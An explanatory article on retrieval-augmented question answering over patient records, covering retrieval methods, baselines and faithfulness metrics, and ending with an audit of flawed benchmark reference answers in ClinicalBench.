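# Retrieval-augmented generation over patient records: when retrieval helps, when it hurts, and how to measure faithfulness

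## How does a language model answer a question from a patient's record?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over patient records is a way to answer questions about one patient with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text. A search selects the parts of the patient's electronic record that look relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The main alternative is to give the model the whole record, or as much of it as fits. Some systems instead store the record as a patient graph, a network of linked facts such as "patient takes metformin", and draw on that.

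Hospitals already use tools that answer questions from the record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes one of them, Scout, which takes a clinician's question or instruction, works on a single patient's record and links every claim in its answer to the source data. The closest published counterpart is Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR. The Scout study covers adoption and use but did not re-test the quality of the answers.

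### What the record contains

Hospital software in the US inherits its layout from the paper chart. Each encounter produces a new document and each author writes a separate one, so the text is organized by time and author rather than by medical problem (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*). A chart holds admission histories, daily progress notes, specialist consultations, nursing notes, notes of telephone calls, radiology reports and, at the end of a hospital stay, a discharge summary. The prose is dense. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives the example of a single sentence that mentions chest pain, a heart attack and a statin, none of which applies to the patient: the patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay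 high.

A patient's record also contains coded tables. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the tables from one Boston hospital. Trained coders there read the signed notes and then record diagnoses as billing codes, up to 39 per stay. Drug orders and doses given are in separate tables, and staff log each dose by scanning the patient's wristband and the medicine. An order shows that someone prescribed warfarin and a scan shows that the patient got a dose on the ward, but neither shows whether the patient takes it at home.

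Much of the text in patient records is copied. Steinkamp and colleagues analyzed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and marked a word as duplicate if it fell in a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all words (50.1%) were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. The true share is probably higher because the method catches only exact repeats. Clinicians copied from their own notes slightly more often than from their colleagues' notes. When an error is copied, it can spread to so many notes that nobody can correct every copy.

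Notes and tables also contradict each other. Annotators for *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 4,101 items in 105 notes with the matching tables and found that 1,168 (28%) did not agree. Discharge summaries were the least consistent, with 727 mismatches among 1,908 items. The 28% figure should be discounted somewhat, because one differing value was enough for a mismatch and roughly a third of the mismatches were times exactly one hour apart, possibly because of a software fault. Still, the annotators could not assume that either the notes or the tables were correct, and a language model is in the same position.

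Patient records can also be very long. A model's context window is the most tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. The median chart in 2022 had 359 notes and 98,308 tokens, a quarter of charts had more than 279,000 tokens, and nearly one in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts exclude radiology and laboratory reports.

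The notes from a single hospital stay can be too long for a model's context window. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) assembled three sets of 200 stays, whose notes averaged 74,000, 75,000 and 108,000 tokens. The longest stay had 1.4 million tokens of notes, too many even for a million-token window. They included only stays of at least a week with at least 15,000 tokens of notes, so an ordinary stay is shorter. Even long notes can be incomplete. For 22.4% of the antibiotics they analysed in one task, the notes lacked the information needed to name the drug and date its use, most often because the patient had come from another hospital.

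### The MIMIC databases

Privacy law prevents researchers from accessing most patient records, so most of the experiments use two databases from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can access these databases after taking a short course and signing an agreement.

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) describes a database of intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. The database includes progress notes, discharge summaries and an average of 380 laboratory measurements per admission. To hide identities, its creators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals between them.

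MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019. Its tables are richer, but it has only two kinds of notes. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Three underscores replace every identifying detail, and Kwon and colleagues point out that the dates inside the notes are also missing, so a system can order the notes by their timestamps but can't tell from a summary which day a drug was stopped. Experiments on MIMIC-IV therefore test a tidier and less complete record than the one a clinician opens, without the daily notes where much of the copying happens.

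### From question to answer

Take an invented patient and the question "Is the patient still taking warfarin?" Warfarin is a blood thinner. Four passages in the record bear on it:

| Chunk | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Discharge summary, 3 March | Started warfarin 5 mg daily for atrial fibrillation. |
| B | Clinic note, 12 August | Warfarin stopped after bleed. Apixaban started. |
| C | Telephone note, 2 September | Wants refill of the new blood thinner. No bleeding. |
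| D | Nursing note, 20 October | Home medications: metoprolol, warfarin 5 mg. |

The right answer is no, because the clinic stopped the drug in August. The October list still includes it because someone copied the list from the spring.

The pipeline first cuts every note into chunks, the short pieces that it will index and retrieve. Myers and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens that overlap slightly, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) used 512 tokens. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used 4,000 characters and kept the note's title and timestamp with each chunk. The timestamp matters for warfarin, because "warfarin 5 mg" without a date doesn't show when that dose applied.

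A keyword search then ranks the chunks by the words they share with the question. The usual formula is BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f_i\,(k_1+1)}{f_i+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of times the question's word $q_i$ occurs in chunk $d$, and IDF is a weight that grows with the rarity of the word, so "warfarin" gets a large weight and "the" gets almost none. The fraction $|d|/\text{avgdl}$ is the chunk's length relative to the average, and it lowers the scores of long chunks. The constant $k_1$ limits the effect of repetition. At the common setting of 1.5, ten mentions in a chunk of average length add only about 2.2 times as much to the score as one mention. BM25 cannot match "warfarin" with "blood thinner" or the brand name Coumadin, which is a problem for clinical notes because they are full of brand names and abbreviations.

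Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, covers that gap. A second, smaller model turns the question and each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. The search ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

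For the example vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A high cosine indicates little more than a shared topic, so a sentence about starting warfarin and one about stopping it can both score high.

Now there are two rankings to merge. Adding the raw scores would be arbitrary, since BM25 has no fixed upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed using only the positions:

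$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+r(d)}$$

where $r(d)$ is the chunk's position in ranking $r$ and $k$ is 60. The constant keeps one search's favourite from dominating. Cormack and colleagues settled on 60 in a pilot experiment in which anything from about 20 to 100 did nearly as well. Suppose that each search returns its best three chunks, D, A, B for keywords and B, C, A for embeddings:

| Chunk | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Sum | Score |
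|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 | 0.03227 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 | 0.03200 |
| D | 1 | none | 1/61 | 0.01639 |
| C | none | 2 | 1/62 | 0.01613 |

The decisive August note ranks first, but only by a small margin, because the keyword search had put it last of its three. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) weights the keyword ranking at 0.70 and the embedding ranking at 0.30, because keyword search did better on the patients in that study. With those weights, the March note that starts the drug (A) scores 0.01605 and moves ahead of the August note that stops it (B), which scores 0.01603.

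Many pipelines add a reranker, which makes a slower, more detailed comparison between the question and only the shortlisted chunks. AlMannaa and colleagues used a reranker that gives every token its own vector. For each token in the question, it finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up the similarity scores of these matches. They fetched twice as many chunks as they needed, reranked them and kept the best 5, 10 or 15. They then sorted those chunks by date so that the model would read them in chronological order. If the warfarin pipeline keeps three chunks, the model reads that the drug was started in March (A), was stopped in August (B) and was on a list in October (D).

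The last step is to combine the dated chunks with the question and some instructions into a prompt, the text that the model receives. For a task on antibiotics, Myers and colleagues included the current date and time, told the model to leave out preventive antibiotics, fixed the output format and gave it wording to use for drugs with unclear dates. Their search used a much simpler query, "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" A good answer about warfarin would say that the drug was stopped in August and that the October list conflicts with this. If the search had missed chunk B, the prompt would have contained only chunks A and D, which agree with each other but are both out of date.

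Some systems vary this sequence. AlMannaa and colleagues also tried replacing each retrieved chunk with the whole note it came from. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* includes an agentic set-up, in which the model chooses the note types, time windows and search terms, and searches the record in several rounds.

### What retrieval has to beat

A retrieval system's score means little without a baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions from a different selection of text. Researchers use several baselines, and the choice strongly affects how good retrieval looks.

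The weakest baseline gives the model no record. Any decent system should beat it, and doing so shows only that the record helped. This baseline is useful mainly for finding questions that a model can answer without reading the record. In tests by AlMannaa and colleagues, one model got 59% of a set of multiple-choice questions right with no notes. They take this as strong evidence of memorization, which is possible with a database as widely used as MIMIC, but the model could also get that score by picking the most plausible options.

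Giving the model only the discharge summary is closer to what a hurried clinician does. A gain over this baseline shows that the rest of the record helps, as long as nothing else changes. But in one of Stinard's comparisons, the rival system received both a patient graph and all the notes, so the gain could come from either. The baseline also can't be used during a stay, because nobody has written the summary yet.

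With a recent-notes baseline, the model gets the latest notes up to a token limit. Myers and colleagues set the limits at 3,000, 5,500 and 8,000 tokens to match 20, 40 and 60 retrieved chunks. Because the amount of text is about equal, this is the cleanest test of whether searching selects better text than recency does. They found that the outcome depends heavily on the question. The last few notes may well show a patient's current drugs, but they are unlikely to list every scan from a three-week stay. Even if retrieval beats this baseline, that doesn't show that selecting text was necessary.

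Testing whether leaving text out lowers accuracy or raises it by removing clutter requires a full-context baseline, in which the model receives all the notes. The result depends on how well a particular model handles long inputs, so it goes out of date quickly. "All the notes" also often means as many as fit. Myers and colleagues capped the input at 128,000 tokens, so for the longest hospital stays their baseline included only the most recent notes.

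AlMannaa and colleagues also gave models only the note that each dataset's makers had marked as containing the answer, information that no system in use has. The difference between scores with the marked note and scores with all the notes estimates how much a model loses by having to find the right passage itself. Other notes can contribute, and retrieval sometimes scored higher than the marked note alone, so the marked-note score is not an upper limit. They also tested models with every note except the marked one. On two sets of questions whose answers lie within a single note, scores stayed close to those with no record. On two sets with open-ended answers, most scores rose, so part of the answer was evidently available elsewhere in the chart.

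### Precision, recall and percentage points

When an answer is a list, three numbers describe it. Suppose that the reference answer, the one a benchmark treats as right, has four drugs, and the model lists five, of which three are correct. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, 3/5 or 60%. Recall is the share of the reference items that the model found, 3/4 or 75%. F1 combines them as

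$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which gives 67% here. F1 stays low if either part is low. In one test by Myers and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 46% and a recall of 2.4% on a list of scans. The plain average would be 24%, while F1 is 4.6%, a fairer description of a list with nearly everything missing. Researchers apply the same measures to the search itself, where recall is the share of the relevant chunks that it found. High recall in the search does not guarantee high recall in the answer, since the model can overlook what is in front of it.

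Myers and colleagues compared date ranges with the Jaccard index, the overlap of two ranges divided by their combined span. If a patient took a drug from 1 to 5 March and the model answers 1 to 10 March, the index is 5/10, or 0.5.

Researchers report differences between systems in percentage points or in relative terms. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is ten percentage points, or a relative gain of 20%. A rise from 2% to 12% is also ten points, but a relative gain of 500%. The same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the baseline is lower.

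## What makes an answer faithful to the record, and how is that checked?

An answer is faithful if the record supports every claim in it. It is correct if it agrees with the clinical truth or, in a benchmark, with the reference answer. It is complete if it contains all the information needed to answer the question. An answer can have one of these properties without the others, and most automatic checks test only one.

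The warfarin patient, whose clinic replaced the drug with apixaban in August, shows how an answer's faithfulness to the record can differ from its correctness. Suppose the patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day, although no note contains that dose. Here are four answers to "Is the patient still taking warfarin?"

| Answer | Faithful? | Correct? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. The clinic stopped it in August after a bleed and started apixaban. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
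| Yes, 5 mg. | Only to the outdated October list | No | No |
| No. The patient now takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. | Not the dose | Yes, by luck | Yes |
| The patient started warfarin in March for atrial fibrillation. | Yes | True as far as it goes | No, the August stop is missing |

"Yes, 5 mg" matches one note and contradicts another, so whether it passes depends on which notes the checker reads and how it handles conflicts. In the answer with the apixaban dose, the model filled in the usual dose and happened to be right. The same guess would be wrong for some older or lighter patients, who take half as much. The answer about March may be the most dangerous, because a hurried reader could take it for a yes and it would still pass a check of its individual claims.

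Researchers also call a model's explanation "faithful" when the reasons it states are the ones that produced its answer. A model might answer "no" and cite the August note, yet give the same answer with that note deleted. Its explanation would then be unfaithful to its reasoning, even though its answer is faithful to the record. Testing for this requires changing the input and checking whether the output changes, because comparing the answer with the record doesn't show what produced the answer.

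### Checking one claim at a time

A single answer can mix supported and unsupported statements, so many checkers work on claims. A language model first splits the answer into short statements that each assert one thing. A search then fetches evidence from the record for each statement. A judge, usually another language model, reads the statement beside its evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed. The score is the share of claims with the first label:

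$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The following answer contains six claims: "The patient started warfarin in March for atrial fibrillation. In August the clinic stopped it after a bleed and started apixaban 5 mg twice a day." The table shows the labels from a checker that finds all four notes and from one whose search misses the August note.

| Claim | All notes found | August note missed |
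|---|---|---|
| The patient started warfarin in March. | Supported | Supported |
| The reason was atrial fibrillation. | Supported | Supported |
| The clinic stopped warfarin in August. | Supported | Contradicted by the October list |
| The reason for stopping was a bleed. | Supported | Not addressed |
| The clinic started apixaban. | Supported | Not addressed |
| The dose is 5 mg twice a day. | Not addressed | Not addressed |
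| **Score** | **5/6 = 83%** | **2/6 = 33%** |

The answer and the record are the same in both columns, but in one the checker's search failed, so it counted three true, documented claims as unsupported. A failed search can also make a wrong answer look faithful. If the search misses the August note, "Yes, 5 mg" scores 100%. This is a particular worry when the checker and the answering system use the same kind of search, since they will tend to miss the same notes and the check will pass errors it should catch.

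The score also depends on the size of the units. If the checker labels whole sentences, the long second sentence fails because of the dose alone, and the score is 1/2, or 50%.

Some systems use the labels to repair the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a loop for general medical questions. The system drafts an answer, splits it into facts, retrieves seven new chunks for each fact and marks the fact true or false. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times, before it rewrites the full answer. With only two labels, such a loop can't distinguish a claim the sources contradict from one they don't mention.

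### Splitting text into claims

Models differ widely in how they split clinical notes into individual facts. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 2,168 procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama 3 8B (1.55 versus 0.60). Llama 3 8B produced fewer facts than sentences, which suggests that it skipped some of the text.

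To score the results, Munnangi and colleagues used entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" entails "There is a pleural effusion on the left side". For a note $d$ with sentences $S$ and a list of extracted facts $C$, fact precision and fact recall are

$$P=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}[d\models c],\qquad R=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}[C\models s]$$

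where a bracket equals 1 if the text on the left fully entails the text on the right and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of extracted facts that the note supports. Recall is the share of the note's sentences that the extracted facts cover. If the note is the record and the facts come from an answer, precision is the faithfulness score above.

When GPT-4o broke discharge summaries into facts, its precision was 97.0% and its recall was 79.0%. Recall rose to 86.9% when fragments were given no weight and dense sentences more weight, so the scoring rule explains part of the low recall. But when medical experts read 20 breakdowns closely, they found only one that captured everything in its note. Some long notes were broken into more than 200 facts that still left out content.

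An unsupported statement that the splitter skips is not counted in the faithfulness score. A splitter can also create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a summary that listed four tests and then three conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model paired every test with every condition, and one resulting claim, which the summary's writer had not intended, was that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye.

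### Judges

The oldest automatic judges are entailment models, fairly small networks trained on pairs of sentences. They take little compute to run but handle clinical shorthand and dense observations poorly. Munnangi and colleagues found that one such model, RoBERTa, consistently did worse than large models such as GPT-4o, so they used GPT-4o to judge all 987,266 text pairs in their dataset.

Seven clinical experts labeled 1,036 of those pairs. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs that the experts accepted (recall), and the experts accepted 86% of the pairs that GPT-4o accepted (precision). GPT-4o therefore accepted about 12% more pairs than the experts did (0.96 / 0.86 ≈ 1.12). A faithfulness score from a judge like this is too high because it counts some unsupported claims as supported. The experts also disagreed with each other on some pairs, with a kappa of 0.67 on those that more than one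 of them labeled, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge may have overrated the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, more than the others. It scored that model's facts at about 84% precision on procedure and nursing notes, while the experts who read 20 breakdowns found 45% of that model's facts correct. The samples differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

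A checker can also work without a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that combines fixed rules for negation, dates, numbers and logical implication with a similarity score. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, it reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. The same input always produces the same verdict, and an auditor can trace the reason. But rules about numbers and negation don't contain medical knowledge, which is a limitation because a clinical claim often uses different words from its evidence.

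Other judges grade a whole text at once. The review *Artificial Authority* describes an experiment by Croxford and colleagues in which o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores agreed well with those of clinicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect). The model took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. A grade for the whole summary is useful for ranking systems, but it doesn't show a clinician which sentence to distrust.

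### VeriFact

VeriFact is a full claim-level checker for patient records, and Chung and colleagues gave it an unusually thorough test. They took 100 patients from MIMIC-III and used two accounts of each patient's last hospital stay, one written by a clinician as part of the discharge summary and one written by Llama 3.1 70B from the notes. They split both accounts into single claims and, separately, into sentences, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labeled each statement against the patient's other notes, and the pool spent 1,618 hours on the work. A majority vote set the final label, and further physicians decided when all three disagreed.

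The labels were "supported", "not supported" and "not addressed". "Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports. A clinician would treat a claim that is absent from the record differently from one that conflicts with it, because the absent claim may be new information.

VeriFact also splits the patient's notes into facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 facts using a mix of keyword and embedding search, reranks them, and passes them with their dates and note types to the judge, again Llama 3.1 70B. In one example, a model wrote an account of a man with an infected bile duct, and VeriFact labeled 27 of its 30 claims (90%) as supported. One of the other three claims was that doctors placed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes show that they placed it for a procedure. Another,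 that the man had arrived vomiting, was labeled "not addressed" because none of the retrieved facts mentioned vomiting. VeriFact would give the same label if the notes did mention it but the search had missed it.

The number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting. When Chung and colleagues raised it from 5 to 50, most labels stayed the same, but a significant share changed, usually to the label that the clinicians had chosen. Agreement with the clinicians was still rising at 50, the most the hardware allowed. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current stay. In any study with a shallow search, some of the claims labeled "unsupported" are therefore probably supported by facts that the search missed.

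On the model-written accounts, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. That comparison is too generous, for two reasons. The 88.5% is for single claims, while the clinicians' figure for sentences is 84.7%. More importantly, VeriFact's figures measure agreement with a consensus, and the clinicians' figures measure agreement with each other, which is harder to achieve because either person can be wrong. If two people each choose the right one of two labels with probability $p$, and err independently, they agree with each other this often:

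$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 88.5% then corresponds to a $p$ of about 94%, and 84.7% to about 92%. By this rough estimate, VeriFact performed about as well as a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims. The estimate shows only the direction of the bias, because the real task had three labels and the clinicians' errors were surely not independent.

Overall agreement was high because most claims in the model-written accounts were supported, and clinicians readily agreed on those. Where at least one of the three clinicians had chosen "not supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%, close to what chance would produce. VeriFact was also weak on unsupported claims. In one of its best configurations, it never applied "not addressed" to a sentence from a model-written account.

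VeriFact agreed less with clinicians on accounts that clinicians had written, matching their labels on only 79.2% of claims even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. The clinicians who wrote these accounts had talked to the patient and read notes from other wards, which MIMIC-III lacks, so many of their statements were probably true but had no support in the available notes. A similar problem would arise if a doctor edited a model's draft and added something learned at the bedside.

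The final version of the study appeared in NEJM AI in December 2025. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time. The matching data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from judges in the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. These open-weight models are well behind the best of December 2026, so a current judge may do better on the same evidence. Even with a better judge, VeriFact would still treat everything in the record as true, including an old error that someone has since corrected, and it could not detect what an account leaves out.

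### Checking for what is missing

To find omissions, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) starts from key facts that clinicians define for each hospital case. A jury of language models then checks whether a summary contains them. The jury agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This is a fairer comparison than VeriFact's, because the jury and the expert are measured against the same panel. However, clinicians must write the list for each case, which is feasible for a test set but not for every question asked on a ward.

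### Scoring citations

Many systems attach citations to their answers so that readers can check the answers. Citation precision is the share of cited passages that are evidence for the answer, and citation recall is the share of that evidence that the answer cites. ArchEHR-QA, a public competition run by researchers at the US National Library of Medicine, scores answers to patients' questions this way. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, built the data by matching each question that a patient had posted on a health forum with an excerpt from a MIMIC note. Annotators marked every sentence of each excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant. A clinician rewrote each question and wrote a reference answer.

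One patient asks whether medication could have cleared the sludge in a bile duct without ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct through an endoscope. The excerpt has eight sentences. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant. A sample answer in the *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. Its scores work out as follows:

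| Scoring | Counts as evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Essential only | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | Essential and supplementary | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% | 60% |

The competition calls this measure "Factuality", but it only compares the sentence numbers an answer cites with the annotators' list of essential sentences. The sample answer cites sentence 3 for the claim that medication such as Zosyn was not enough to flush out the stones. Zosyn is an antibiotic, and sentence 3 recommends it after pus was found in the duct. Nobody had tried to dissolve the stones with it. The answer loses points because sentence 3 is not on the list, and the same false claim would lose none if it cited an essential sentence. An invented sentence with no citation can also avoid a penalty, since the rules in BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025* allow the scoring to ignore unsupported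 sentences.

The other half of the 2025 score, "Relevance", compares the answer with a reference text, using measures of shared words, shared medical concepts and similar meaning. One of these, AlignScore, measures factual consistency. In many other settings it compares a text with its source, but in the final scoring of ArchEHR-QA it compared the system's answer with the clinician's answer. A true, well-documented claim that the clinician left out can therefore lower the score, and an error that the clinician also made can raise it. Readers of a study that reports "faithfulness" need to know what the researchers compared the answer with, especially as reference answers have defects of their own.

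Twenty-nine teams entered in 2025, and 24 of them were scored on 100 test cases. The organizers' baseline, Llama 3.3 70B with simple instructions, made few citations, but most were correct, with a strict precision of 65.3% and a recall of 32.8%. The team LAMAR had the best strict F1 (58.8%) and the best overall score (46.9%). Before these final scores, the organizers had ranked the same submissions using preliminary sentence labels, with the note excerpts and questions as the reference text. DMIS Lab came first in that ranking and 19th in the final one. Its strict F1 fell from 58.6% to 52.8%, while its Relevance score fell from 48.8% to 15.4%, so most of the drop came from the change of reference text.

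The 2026 competition divided the work into four subtasks. Test sets had 47 cases for the first three subtasks and 147 for the last. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, list the best results:

| Subtask | Measure | Best score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the patient's question in at most 15 words | Similarity to the clinician's version | 31.2 | HealthNLP_Ret. |
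| Select the evidence sentences | Strict F1 | 63.7 | Neural1.5 |
| Write an answer of at most 75 words | Similarity to the clinician's answer | 36.3 | WisPerMed |
| Link each sentence of the clinician's answer to its evidence | F1 | 81.5 | BIT.UA-AAUBS |

A good answer in different words scores low on similarity, so a score of 36.3 does not mean that 36% of the answers were right. The linking subtask comes closest to real citation checking, because it tests whether a particular sentence supports a particular statement. But the statements come from a clinician, so its score doesn't measure how well systems cite evidence for their own claims.

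Selecting evidence is partly a matter of judgment, because two careful doctors could easily differ on whether a sentence is essential or supplementary. Majeedi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times and kept the sentences it selected in at least three runs. Precision was 60.2% under strict scoring and 77.8% under lenient scoring, which also accepts sentences that annotators marked as supplementary. About 44% of the selections that strict scoring counted as wrong were therefore supplementary sentences.

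Systems can also trade precision for recall. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, combined o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On the 20 development cases, keeping only the sentences that a majority of runs selected gave 72.9% precision and 42.2% recall. Keeping any sentence that at least one run selected gave 64.7% precision and 63.6% recall, and raised F1 from 53.4% to 64.2%. They conclude that missing evidence appears more harmful than including extra sentences. That is right for F1 on these cases, but F1 doesn't measure harm to patients or the time clinicians lose on irrelevant citations.

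All these scores come from short excerpts, about 380 words on average in the 2025 test set. They measure how well a model picks evidence from text already selected for it. They don't measure how well it finds that text among hundreds of notes.

### Is a sound inference a hallucination?

A hallucination is usually defined as a statement that the source doesn't support, but people disagree about how much a reader may infer from the source. This question comes up constantly in medicine. For example, a doctor will infer that a patient who takes metformin has diabetes, which is usually correct, but metformin has other uses.

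*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from Augnito Research, argues that strict checking penalizes good clinical reasoning. A language model wrote SOAP notes, a standard format that includes the doctor's assessment and plan, from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A judge instructed to reject anything not directly stated flagged 35.2% of claims on average. A second judge, which accepted medically reasonable inferences and could look up terms in a medical knowledge base, flagged 9.1%. Human reviewers flagged 10.4%. The paper argues that a note that only repeats the patient's words is a poor one, and that penalizing inference would train models to write such notes.

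The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% overstates the role of inference, because the lenient judge did more than allow inferences. It also accepted paraphrases and treated brand and generic drug names as equivalent, and hardly anyone would call those hallucinations. It looked for evidence in all the facts from the conversation, whereas the strict judge could reject a mention of a penicillin allergy in the plan because the allergy was listed in another section. The lenient judge and the human reviewers had similar averages, but they may not have flagged the same claims. The proposed boundary between acceptable inference and unacceptable speculation is also unclear where it matters most. The example of speculation is a family history of diabetes in a patient who reported no family history, which is a contradiction rather than speculation.

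*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* applied a strict standard to a language model's explanations of patients' risk of returning to the emergency department. The evaluators counted inferences not grounded in the documentation as hallucinations. If an explanation mentioned that a patient was homeless, they looked for it in the notes and did not accept a guess from demographic data. Such a guess might be right for many patients and still put a false and damaging statement in one person's chart. FactEHR also requires full entailment, and VeriFact's label definitions classify partly supported claims as "not supported".

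The strict rule is the better default for questions about a record. Inference is more acceptable in a draft SOAP note, which is meant to include a clinician's interpretation and which a clinician can correct before signing. Someone who asks whether a patient has an ulcer usually wants to know whether a doctor has diagnosed one. If the model answers "yes" because the patient has burning pain and has taken ibuprofen for months, it presents its inference as a documented diagnosis. If someone then pastes that answer into a note, later readers and searches will find an ulcer in the record.

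But the strict rule, if applied too literally, rejects claims that every doctor would accept. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) handles these claims by separating the patient's facts from general medical knowledge. Its example claim is that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, when the medication table lists only nitroprusside. DOSSIER maps the terms to a standard medical vocabulary, and a language model writes a database query that joins the patient's medications to a store of medical facts, including the fact that nitroprusside is a vasodilator. The claim passes, and a reader can see which part came from the record and which from general medical knowledge. This works when the connecting fact is true by definition. For the ulcer, the connecting fact is only probable, so the claim should be labeled "inferred".

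## How often are the scores and the reference answers wrong?

Software now writes many benchmark reference answers, and researchers sometimes publish scores before a physician has checked all of those answers. ClinicalBench is an unusually well-documented example of what can go wrong, because Stinard released the questions, the reference answers, the scoring program, the models' answers and the physicians' ratings.

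ClinicalBench has 400 questions about 43 MIMIC-IV patients. An extraction pipeline found conditions and drugs in the patients' notes and gave each a label such as present, absent or historical. A language model then wrote the first reference answers from that output. After a pilot review, Stinard, an emergency physician, corrected 54 of the answers. All the published scores use the corrected set.

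### The audit of the references

Stinard then audited 120 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered each question twice, once without the patient's record and once with the help of a patient graph, and Stinard did not know which answer was which. Stinard rated the reference answer alongside each of the two, making 241 ratings with one repeat. Stinard rated the reference fully correct in 44% of them and outright wrong in 29.5%.

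| Category | Questions in ClinicalBench | Ratings in the audit | Reference not fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between admissions | 30 | 31 | 100% |
| Historical | 50 | 30 | 63.3% |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 40 | 60.0% |
| Current state | 50 | 30 | 56.7% |
| Negation | 110 | 10 | 50.0% |
| Sequence | 40 | 40 | 50.0% |
| Conditional | 20 | 20 | 45.0% |
| Duration | 30 | 20 | 35.0% |
| Family history | 30 | 20 | 30.0% |
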